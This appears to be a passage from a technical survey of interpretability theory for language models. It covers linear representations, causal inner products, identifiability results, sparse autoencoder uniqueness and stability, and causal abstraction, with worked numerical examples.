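- a steering vector that makes feminine words more likely when added to a(x), without changing the language

The first gives the second almost immediately. Taking the ratio of two probabilities cancels the normalisation, so

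log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = a(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If all such differences are positive multiples of one vector γ_G, then a(x)ᵀγ_G gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair. A probe trained on labelled texts could treat signs of French as evidence of masculinity if the French texts in its training set were mostly about men, whereas the probe γ_G doesn't depend on that correlation.

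A steering vector λ_G has to meet more conditions than a probe direction. Adding λ_G to the activation changes the log-odds for gender in proportion to λ_Gᵀγ_G, which must be positive, and the log-odds for language in proportion to λ_Gᵀγ_L, which must be zero. The corresponding product must also be zero for every other concept that is causally separable from gender. The steering direction therefore depends on these other concepts as well as on gender, while the probe direction depends only on gender.

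In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Park and colleagues found directions for concepts including gender, translation, plurals and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for the relation between a whole and its parts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that their definition covers only concepts with two values that pairs of single tokens can express. No such pair expresses truthfulness, for example, and one pair can illustrate several concepts at once.

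### Why angles need a justification

Researchers often use a probe's direction as a steering vector, or take a small cosine between two directions as evidence that the concepts are unrelated. Both practices depend on angles, which the model's predictions do not determine.

To see this, choose any invertible matrix T. Replace every output vector γ(y) by Tγ(y) and every activation a(x) by (Tᵀ)⁻¹a(x). The new logit is

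((Tᵀ)⁻¹a(x))ᵀ Tγ(y) = a(x)ᵀT⁻¹Tγ(y) = a(x)ᵀγ(y),

so every prediction stays the same. One can also add the same constant vector to all the output vectors, because this raises all the logits for a given text equally and the normalisation removes the difference.

Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 1) and the direction for language is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. If we double the first coordinate of the output vectors and halve the first coordinate of the activations, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is now 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the two concepts look related.

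Steering gender with the probe direction now also changes language. Before the stretch, adding (1, 1) to an activation changed the log-odds for gender by 2 and for language by 0. After it, adding the new probe direction (2, 1) changes them by 5 and 3. The correct steering vector is (½, 1), which restores the original changes of 2 and 0. A change of coordinates transforms steering vectors in the same way as activations, and probes in the same way as output vectors, so a steering vector and a probe can be equal in one coordinate system and differ in another.

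Park and colleagues' remedy is a different inner product, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. In the stretched example, M can be the diagonal matrix with entries ¼ and 1. Then ⟨(2, 1), (2, −1)⟩ = 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the two directions are orthogonal. Multiplying the probe direction (2, 1) by M gives the correct steering vector, (½, 1). Park et al. prove more generally that, given enough separable concepts to span the space, a causal inner product turns each concept's word-pair direction into its steering direction, so all three definitions agree.

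Finding M from the concepts would require a long list of them. Park and colleagues instead assume that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, so knowing that a word is French doesn't help much in predicting its gender. Under this assumption, the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors is one possible choice of M. Making d concepts orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves d degrees of freedom, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among the remaining options. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same kind of transformed space.

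Orthogonality under the inner product defined by M is weak evidence that the model treats two concepts as separate. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports the same orthogonality nearly everywhere, including where the theory does not predict it. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, and using the inverse covariance can produce the same effect. M comes from the vocabulary and not from the concepts under test, so orthogonality could have been real evidence if it had appeared only where the theory predicts it.

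### What a fixed network settles

Researchers work with one trained set of weights rather than an abstract set of equivalent models, so the cosine between two directions is a definite number. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but they argue that if changing the weights can alter the cosine without changing any of the model's outputs, the cosine is a property of those weights and not of the function they compute.

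How much freedom an architecture leaves depends on where one reads the activation. In LLaMA-2, the step before the output layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Halving the first factor and doubling the first coordinate of every output vector exactly reproduces the stretch in the example. The architecture has no comparable place for an arbitrary matrix T, so a fixed network rules out most of the transformations that the output formula allows.

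Queries and keys inside an attention head can be transformed more freely. The head compares them by dot product, so multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the dot products unchanged. Many current models encode word positions by rotating pairs of coordinates, which permits fewer of these transformations but still allows some that change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding tokens whose keys have similar directions. It could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

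Fixing the weights removes the freedom in T, but retraining restores it, because the prediction loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not push a new run towards the same T. The initialisation or the optimiser may still favour similar angles each time, but this has to be tested. A claim that an angle holds for more than one network therefore needs evidence that the angle recurs across training runs.

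Lengths need even more justification than angles. Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for refusal from the difference between two average activations. Its length mattered when they added it to an activation, but only its direction mattered when they removed the activation's component along it. Both interventions changed the model's behaviour, but Yao and colleagues argue that they support different claims, which the phrase "a single refusal direction" conflates. By contrast, T does not affect whether a linear probe can read a concept or how many dimensions the concept occupies. Some versions of the hypothesis include geometric requirements. For example, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adopt a version in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that requires the directions to be nearly orthogonal, a property that T can destroy.

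### What next-token prediction determines

The symmetry shows that a model's predictions leave its representations undetermined by at least an invertible matrix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that this matrix is the only ambiguity for a large family of models.

For language models, the argument is short. Suppose two models with activations a and a′ of the same dimension d give every word the same probability after every text. Choose a reference word y₀. The log-odds of any word against y₀ must be the same in both models, so

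a(x)ᵀ(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = a′(x)ᵀ(γ′(y) − γ′(y₀)).

Now choose d words for which the differences γ(y) − γ(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ contain the corresponding differences from the second model. Then Lᵀa(x) = L′ᵀa′(x), and therefore

a(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ a′(x).

The same matrix converts the second model's activations into the first's for every text, even if the two models compute them differently. If the first model's activations also span all d dimensions, this matrix is invertible. The diversity condition requires both the output differences and the activations to span all d dimensions.

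Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped this condition and the assumption that the two models have the same dimension. They proved that two models with the same predictions must agree, up to an invertible linear map, only on the part of the activation that affects the predictions. For example, suppose activations have three coordinates but the output vectors all have zero in the third. The third coordinate could then be any function of the text without affecting the predictions.

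Models that make the same predictions also share some linear properties. For example, when a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", the part of the activation that determines the answer may, in some models, be a linear function, plus a constant, of the activation for the text alone. A linear probe can then predict the model's answer before the model has seen the question. If this holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same predictions, provided that the property concerns only the part of the activation that affects those predictions. The proof is essentially that a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

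The result also clarifies what parallel word pairs mean. The difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest", within the part that affects predictions, exactly when one set of log-odds is a constant multiple of the other:

log [P("easy" | x) / P("easiest" | x)] = β log [P("lucky" | x) / P("luckiest" | x)] for every text x.

This is a claim about the model's predictions alone, so one could test it without looking at any activations.

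However, these theorems require the two models' predictions to be exactly equal. Real models have limited capacity and may have different vocabularies. The output formula also gives every string a positive probability, unlike the distribution of real text. Nor do the theorems explain why plots of the main directions of variation often show parallel word pairs, when distortions in the unused part of the activation could have hidden them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training favours some equivalent models over others.

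The theorems also don't identify individual concepts, because the arbitrary matrix they allow can still mix sentiment with topic. Nelson and colleagues report that ICA can resolve this linear ambiguity in off-the-shelf pretrained models, but this adds ICA's own assumptions. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that Roeder's theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true factors. The theorem therefore shows that learned representations are stable, but it doesn't show that they recover those factors.

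### From predictions to latent concepts

Linking activations to the concepts behind a text requires assumptions about how the text was produced. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) made such assumptions and argued that the output formula and the usual training loss favour linear structure. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) derived a more explicit formula for the link, without assuming that the concepts can be recovered exactly from the text.

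They assume that discrete latent concepts c generate both the text x and the next word y, which are independent of each other given c. If sentiment and topic each have two values, c has four possible combinations. A reader who knows how texts arise could assign each combination a probability after reading x, which is the posterior p(c | x). The theorem gives

a(x) ≈ B [log p(c = c₁ | x), …, log p(c = cₗ | x)]ᵀ + b,

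where l is the number of combinations, B is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The derivation equates two expressions for the probability of the next word, one from the model's output formula and one from the assumed concepts. Comparing d words with a reference word then gives d linear equations for a(x).

This requires four further conditions:

1. The model has learned the true probabilities of the next word.
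2. The output vectors satisfy the diversity condition.
3. The text and the next word together nearly determine the concepts.
4. The words used for the diversity condition differ little in what they imply about the concepts, both on their own and in context.

The last condition is restrictive for words like "delightful", which strongly indicates sentiment. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a single word typically reflects only a few of the concepts. The theorem needs the condition to hold for only d + 1 words, but that is still thousands of words in a large model.

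If the conditions hold, the activations of two texts that differ in one binary concept differ along a single direction, by an amount that depends only on how the posterior of that concept changes. For positive sentiment, the activation along this direction measures how confident one should be that the text is positive, not how positive it is. Raising the probability of positive sentiment from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4, so the second step moves the activation slightly further.

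"Up to a linear map" is a weaker guarantee here than in Roeder's theorem, because B need not be invertible. Twenty binary concepts have more than a million combinations, while an activation has only thousands of coordinates. Different posteriors can therefore produce the same activation, so one can't always recover the posterior from the activation.

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with known binary concepts. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts when the data contain more information about the concepts. For language models, they took 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' word pairs. For each concept, they computed the average difference between activations and trained a linear classifier. In LLaMA and Pythia models, each classifier aligned closely with the difference for its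 own concept and much less with the others. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because a classifier trained to separate two groups tends to point along the difference between them, and unrelated vectors in high dimensions tend to have small dot products anyway.

### Days of the week

The best-known evidence against the strong version comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months as points around another. To find such shapes, they grouped similar atoms of a sparse autoencoder and examined the activations that each group reconstructed.

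A circle can't be reduced to one direction without losing information. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps around the circle, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first axis. That axis therefore separates Monday from the other days, but not Tuesday from Sunday. A fixed steering vector for "one day later" fails too. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which moves Thursday backwards to an angle between Wednesday and Thursday.

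Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation along the circle, the model's answer changed as predicted. This is stronger evidence than the shape alone, because a circle could appear in a plot without the model using it.

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), defends the linear view by arguing that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace just as a line is. The activation can still be a sum of contributions from different features, even if some features need two coordinates. This reply is compatible with the output symmetry, because an invertible matrix maps a plane to another plane. But the matrix can turn a circle into an ellipse, so the evidence supports the plane and the cyclic order of the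 days better than the circular shape.

The reply also weakens the hypothesis. The whole activation space is itself a linear subspace, so learning that a concept lies in a subspace is informative only if the subspace is small. Even within a small subspace, the concept's values could be arranged in different ways. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, as if points between Monday and Tuesday also had a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes this, using 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. An activation might fall between two days because the model represents an intermediate time, or because the preceding words shift all seven days together. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the final weekday with each of the seven in turn and kept the rest of the text the same. They concluded that the weekdays do not form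 a continuous ring.

Subspaces don't account for every counterexample. Lee and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers, so position depends on a vector's size rather than its direction.

The simplest linear picture, in which an activation is the sum of one vector per concept, also fails to capture order, because the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 7, 1, 2 have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks instead add up vectors for bindings, such as "2 in first place". The vector for a binding is the product of a vector for the content and one for the position, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate vector for every combination.

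They fitted this model to recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When its approximation replaced the network's own encoding, the network still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. For three large language models reading sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the approximation explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations. The researchers knew the structure of these sentences in advance, and the structure of ordinary prose is much harder to specify. The proposal keeps the linear sum, but the terms are bindings. It accounts for analogies between word pairs because subtraction cancels the shared bindings.

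### Where directions appear

The theory and the experiments mostly concern different parts of the network. Park, Jiang and their colleagues derive their results from the output formula, so the results apply only to the last layer. Yet Lee and colleagues find that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and that several of the nonlinear representations come from the last layer. Nobody has a good explanation for this. A theorem about the last layer can't justify a probe in a middle layer, although researchers often cite it to do so.

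Whether a concept corresponds to a direction also depends on how one defines the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate. The network's activations contained the information in both cases, but a piece's colour depends jointly on whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and a single direction can't represent that combination.

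Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general linear representation hypothesis with claims about one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs. A feature has a linear representation in that layer if some linear function of the layer's activation predicts the feature on those inputs with an average error below a stated tolerance. A probe can establish that such a representation exists, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

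The claim that a model represents a relation linearly is true for some relations and false for others. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the relation between countries and their capitals has a linear form, but the relation between companies and their chief executives does not. Merullo and colleagues, as reported by Lee and colleagues, found that linear relations tend to appear when the related words often occur together in the training data. It is not known whether this frequency causes the linear form.

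## Concepts as entries in a learned sparse dictionary

Nobody can list in advance everything a language model represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need such a list, because they learn their atoms from unlabelled activations.

### More concepts than dimensions

If each concept had its own orthogonal direction, a layer with 768 dimensions could hold at most 768 concepts. Superposition would let it hold more, but the directions would overlap somewhat.

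*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, with two concepts in one dimension. The concepts f₁ and f₂ are independent, each present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive h as the first concept, negative h as the second and zero as neither is wrong only when both are present and cancel. If p is 0.01, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder explains 99% of each concept's variance. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the concepts are. Representing two concepts accurately in one dimension therefore requires both rare concepts and a nonlinear decoder.

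Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks learn by themselves to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and rebuild them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

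Larger spaces have room for many more nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, but these small overlaps add up. If 40 concepts of equal size are active and we read one by projecting the activation onto its direction, the other 39 typically shift the reading by about √39 × 0.036 ≈ 0.23 of the concept's own value. A decoder that works out jointly which few concepts are active can remove this interference, and SAEs are meant to do this.

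The evidence for superposition is clearest in toy models, where researchers know the features. In language models, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence, though often cited, because they can also occur without superposition. For example, if a network stores two concepts in orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts.

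### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the atoms φ₁, …, φₘ, with many more atoms than dimensions. An SAE processes an activation a in three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and computes one score per atom, u = W(a − b).
2. The sparsifier turns most scores into zeros. A ReLU removes the negative ones, while TopK keeps the k largest and removes the rest. The result is the code α.
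3. The decoder adds up the chosen atoms, â = Φα + b.

Training adjusts W, Φ and b to reduce the squared error ‖a − â‖². With TopK, k fixes the sparsity, so the loss is just this error. A ReLU alone leaves too many coefficients positive, so ReLU SAEs add an L1 penalty, λΣ|αᵢ|. Their atoms must also have fixed length, because otherwise doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

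The L1 penalty shrinks coefficients below their correct values. For a single atom whose correct coefficient is c, (c − α)² + λα is smallest at α = c − λ/2. TopK doesn't have this bias, but it uses the same number of atoms for a simple text as for a complicated one.

SAEs take little compute to train. For *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 atoms on 512 million activations from the language model Pythia-160M in about four hours. After training, researchers look at the inputs that activate each latent and try to name it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew in language models, and to barbers and dog shadows in vision models. SAEs can therefore find concepts, such as dog shadows, that few people would have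 thought to train a probe for. Some latents also work as steering vectors.

A latent with a good name could still be one of many equally good ways to divide up the same activations.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Suppose first that we know the dictionary Φ and want the code of one activation. If two codes α and α′, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same activation, then Φ(α − α′) = 0, and α − α′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, α − α′ must be zero, so the code is unique.

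Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in a plane: φ₁ = (1, 0) for enthusiasm, φ₂ = (0, 1) for science and φ₃ = (1, 1)/√2 for praise of science. Any two of them are linearly independent, so codes with a single atom are unique. For example, the only such code for (3, 3) is 3√2 φ₃. If the activations lie on these three lines, any three-atom dictionary that uses one atom per activation must have an atom along each line, so the dictionary is also unique apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

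If codes can use two atoms, the condition requires every four atoms to be independent, which is impossible in a plane. The activation (2, 1) now has three codes:

- 2φ₁ + φ₂
- φ₁ + √2 φ₃
- 2√2 φ₃ − φ₂

Excluding negative coefficients leaves the first two codes. The L1 penalty selects the second because its coefficients add up to 2.41 instead of 3, but that is no evidence that the network built the activation this way. The choice of code affects what remains when someone tries to erase enthusiasm by setting the coefficient of φ₁ to zero. The first code leaves (0, 1), which is science alone, while the second leaves (1, 1), which is still praise of science.

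When the dictionary is also unknown, uniqueness depends on the data as well. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that the atoms and codes are unique up to order and scale if every 2k atoms are linearly independent and every set of k atoms occurs in enough varied activations.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a second dictionary of m atoms also represents every activation as a combination of k atoms, and let C be the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. Take more than (k − 1)C activations that use the same k atoms in the first dictionary, such that any k of these activations are linearly independent. The second dictionary has only C sets of k atoms, so at least k of these activations must use the same set. Those k activations span a k-dimensional subspace, so both sets of atoms must span that subspace.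 Repeating this for other sets matches the subspaces of the two dictionaries. Each atom lies along the line where all the subspaces containing it meet, so the atoms match too.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to noisy data, with an error in the atoms that grows in proportion to the noise. It also shows that not every set of k atoms has to occur. If we arrange the m atoms in a circle, the m sets of k neighbours are enough, because each atom is the only one shared by all the sets that contain it. The theorem still needs an upper limit on the size of the dictionary. Without one, we could give every activation its own atom, and every code would have a single non-zero entry.

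### Why the theorem does not settle practice

With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 40, the theorem requires every set of 80 atoms to be linearly independent. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that almost every dictionary meets this condition when the space has at least 2k dimensions, so a dictionary drawn at random from a continuous distribution would meet it with probability one.

Trained dictionaries aren't random, however. Since ReLU and TopK don't allow negative coefficients, SAEs often learn one atom for a direction and another for its opposite. Two exactly opposite atoms are linearly dependent, so the condition fails even for k = 1. The codes may still be unique because their coefficients can't be negative, but the classical theorem doesn't cover that case. Checking the condition is also NP-hard in general.

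Perfect reconstruction of activations does not guarantee that a dictionary meets the independence condition. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must meet it. The argument relies on the encoder recovering every code with k atoms from its decoded activation. If this holds, no two such codes can produce the same activation, but perfect reconstruction does not establish that it holds. With the three atoms above and k = 2, an encoder that always uses φ₁ and φ₂ perfectly reconstructs every activation with positive coordinates, although the three atoms are dependent. This encoder never recovers a code containing φ₃.

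The amount of data is another problem. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096, so even Garfinkle and Hillar's less data-intensive guarantee requires about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ activations. No real training set comes near that number, though it is a sufficient number and may be far more than necessary. Some earlier theorems required only k + 1 activations per set of atoms. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) criticizes them for also imposing a non-degeneracy condition that basically assumes uniqueness.

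Linear independence also doesn't measure how close atoms are to being dependent. Two atoms one degree apart are independent, but moving an activation of length 1 by 0.017 is enough to change its code from the first atom alone to the second alone. Any SAE with reconstruction errors larger than that can't reliably distinguish the two atoms.

Finally, the encoder may not find the right code even when it is unique. In the three-atom example, the coefficient of φ₁ is a₁ for activations built from φ₁ and φ₂, but a₁ − a₂ for those built from φ₁ and φ₃. A standard encoder computes each score from one fixed weighted sum, so it can't give the correct coefficient in both cases. More generally, Shi and colleagues describe how reading every combination of k active features with one linear map requires the layer's width to grow almost as fast as k², while methods that solve for the sparse code separately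 for each activation need a width roughly proportional to k, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases.

### Stable atoms and stable codes

Nelson and colleagues developed a theory of run-to-run stability in SAEs. An SAE is stable in this sense if two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The theory allows for reconstruction error and depends only on the combinations of atoms that the SAE actually uses.

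Their first theorem shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes. Its simplest case has four atoms in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The point (3, 3) is the sum of the first two atoms, each multiplied by 3, and also the sum of the last two, each multiplied by √5. Two runs could therefore learn the same dictionary and reconstruct every activation equally well, but differ in which concepts they mark as active.

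The general construction puts all the atoms in a k-dimensional subspace. In the Pythia example, all 4,096 atoms would have to lie in a 40-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space, and such an SAE could not reconstruct most of the activation. The theorem therefore proves that the problem can occur, but gives no evidence about how often it occurs in trained SAEs.

The second theorem gives conditions under which both atoms and codes are stable. It uses a quantitative version of linear independence, the restricted isometry property:

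(1 − δ)‖α‖² ≤ ‖Φα‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖α‖².

If δ is close to 0, an activation is about as long as its code. If δ reaches 1, some non-zero code can produce an activation of zero. For two atoms of length 1, δ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them.

The classical property must hold for every sufficiently sparse code, which is infeasible to check. Nelson and colleagues' approximate version covers only pairs of codes that occur in the data, and requires the inequality for every combination of the atoms that appear in either code. In the three-atom example, if only single-atom codes occur, each pair involves at most two atoms and the property holds with δ = 0.71. If one code uses φ₁ and φ₂ and another uses φ₁ and φ₃, the inequality must hold for every combination of all three atoms, and it fails because φ₁ + φ₂ − √2 φ₃ = 0.

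The theorem makes four main assumptions:

1. The approximate property holds with some δ < 1 in both runs.
2. For each atom, two codes occur that have only that atom in common. For any two atoms, there are also two codes with no atoms in common, each containing one of them.
3. For each set of k atoms that occurs, the coefficients vary in all k directions.
4. Both runs reconstruct every activation to within a small distance ε.

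The atoms and codes of the two runs then match, up to order and sign, with errors that go to zero as ε does. The proof matches subspaces as in the classical theorem, but allows them to be slightly tilted.

Nelson and colleagues later checked the core of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original third assumption was too weak. It guaranteed k varied activations that share a set of atoms in one run, but the proof requires those activations to share a set in the other run too. The version above includes the correction.

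The fourth assumption is very strict. Even when δ = 0, the proof requires ε to be at most ζ/(24√k), where ζ measures how varied the coefficients are and can't be much above 1 for activations of length 1. For k = 40, the error must be below about 0.007. Nelson and colleagues scaled their activations to length 1, and their SAEs for Pythia had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18. A typical error was therefore about 0.4, which is too large for the theorem to apply. The limit may be stricter than necessary, since one of their tests on artificial data produced almost identical codes with an error of about 0.03.

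It's also uncertain whether real dictionaries meet the first assumption. Nelson and colleagues report that the dictionaries approximately meet it, but the measure they use could miss exact linear dependences. It averages the squared deviation from 1 over the eigenvalues of ΦₛᵀΦₛ, where Φₛ contains the 80 atoms being tested. An exact linear dependence makes one eigenvalue zero, which adds only 1/80 = 0.0125 to the average. The measured values for Pythia were between 0.11 and 0.18, so several such dependences could go unnoticed.

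The theory still helps locate the causes of instability. Based on it, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative coefficients, so that one atom can represent two opposite directions. They also penalised near-dependence and tried an encoder that refines its code in five steps. These changes improved stability in some settings and reduced it in others.

### Recovering the true features

In *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an SAE recovers the features that produced the activations. They assume n independent, non-negative features, each absent with probability S. A toy network compresses these features linearly into fewer dimensions, and an SAE is trained to undo the compression. As S approaches 1, the true atoms minimise the reconstruction error if the SAE has at least n latents, and they are the only solution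 if it has exactly n.

In this limit, almost every non-zero activation contains exactly one feature, so the problem resembles the single-atom case above. The limit is far from ordinary conditions. If there are 200 features and each is absent 99% of the time, only 31% of the non-zero activations contain exactly one. This share reaches 99% only when each feature is absent 99.99% of the time. By contrast, the Pythia SAEs use 40 atoms for every activation.

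Cui and colleagues also claim that extreme sparsity is necessary, but their argument doesn't show this. Their counterexample has three features with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first two are active. They report that the SAE finds only the first, but with a ReLU the scores are 1, 1 and −1, so the SAE finds both. A better counterexample would activate the second and third features equally, because their atoms would cancel and no decoder could detect them. Even this would show only that some dictionaries fail. The classical theorem allows unique codes with many active atoms if the dictionary and the data meet its conditions.

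### What the loss and the encoder assume

Even a perfectly optimised SAE can miss a concept that the network encodes along a direction. Suppose a network adds φ₁ = (1, 0) for every text about science and φ₂ = (0, 1) if the text is about physics. The activation is then (1, 0) for biology and (1, 1) for physics. With the network's own atoms, the coefficients add up to 1 for biology and 2 for physics. A dictionary containing φ₁ and φ₃ = (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs both texts exactly with one atom each, and its coefficients add up to 1 and √2. Its loss is lower, so training will tend to find latents for "physics" and "science other than physics", but none for science in general.

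Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty never contains a latent that is active only when another latent is active. This explains why a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into separate latents for its digits and letters in larger SAEs. Such splitting is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. The example also violates Nelson and colleagues' second assumption, because φ₂ never occurs without φ₁.

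Dorrell also shows that as the dictionary grows without limit, the optimal solution assigns an atom to every separate ray of activations. The concepts an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the number of atoms, which the researcher chooses, even if a theorem guarantees a unique solution for a fixed dictionary size.

The encoder's form also builds in assumptions, because it limits the region of activation space in which a latent can be active. Hindupur and colleagues derived these regions for several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. They also designed SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from learned prototypes and gives the nearest ones positive weights that add up to 1.

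| Type of SAE | Where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | In a union of cone-like regions | Concepts differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Concepts are separated by distance |

If three concepts sit at −2, 0 and 2 on a line, for example, no single threshold separates the middle one from the other two. Hindupur and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version with clusters of points at different distances from the origin. They scored how well the best latents picked out each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most about 0.5 on one it couldn't. SpaDE reached 1 on both.

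A second test used clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no small k worked for every cluster. The other types used more latents for the larger clusters. This difference could matter in language models, where some concepts seem to need one direction and others, such as the days of the week, need a plane.

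But the concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. An enthusiastic article about science combines two concepts, enthusiasm and science, and sparse sums are supposed to describe such combinations. The tests show that the choice of encoder changes which concepts an SAE can find, but they are little help in choosing an encoder for a language model.

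## Concepts as variables in a causal model the network implements

A probe that accurately predicts sentiment from a network's activations shows that they contain information about sentiment, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network that selects articles for a science magazine to reprint might have activations that contain information about the writer's age, even if age never affects its selections. Under the causal definition, age would not be a concept the network has for this task.

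Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and activation functions are, in one sense, already a complete causal explanation of its outputs. But nobody can follow that explanation, so researchers replace it with a simpler model. That model could be plausible but unrelated to what happens inside the network. To rule this out, it must also predict the effects of interventions on the network's internal states. Networks suit this test better than brains or economies because researchers can measure and set every internal value exactly.

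Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. An intervention can also test the other two. If we set the part to the wrong value, the output should be wrong in the way the simpler causal model predicts.

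### From causal models to constructive abstraction

A deterministic structural causal model is a pair M = (V, F). V is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and F contains one mechanism per variable, which computes that variable's value from the values of other variables. Run(M) is the list of all the variables' values after every mechanism has been applied. A hard intervention, do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x.

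The standard example is the equality task, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Psychologists use the task to test abstract reasoning; humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can. The obvious high-level model H has two intermediate variables and an output:

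B₁ = [x₁ = x₂], B₂ = [x₃ = x₄], C = [B₁ = B₂],

where the brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Now take a small network L that solves the task when each object is 0 or 1, simplified from one by Geiger, Harding and Icard. Its first layer has four neurons:

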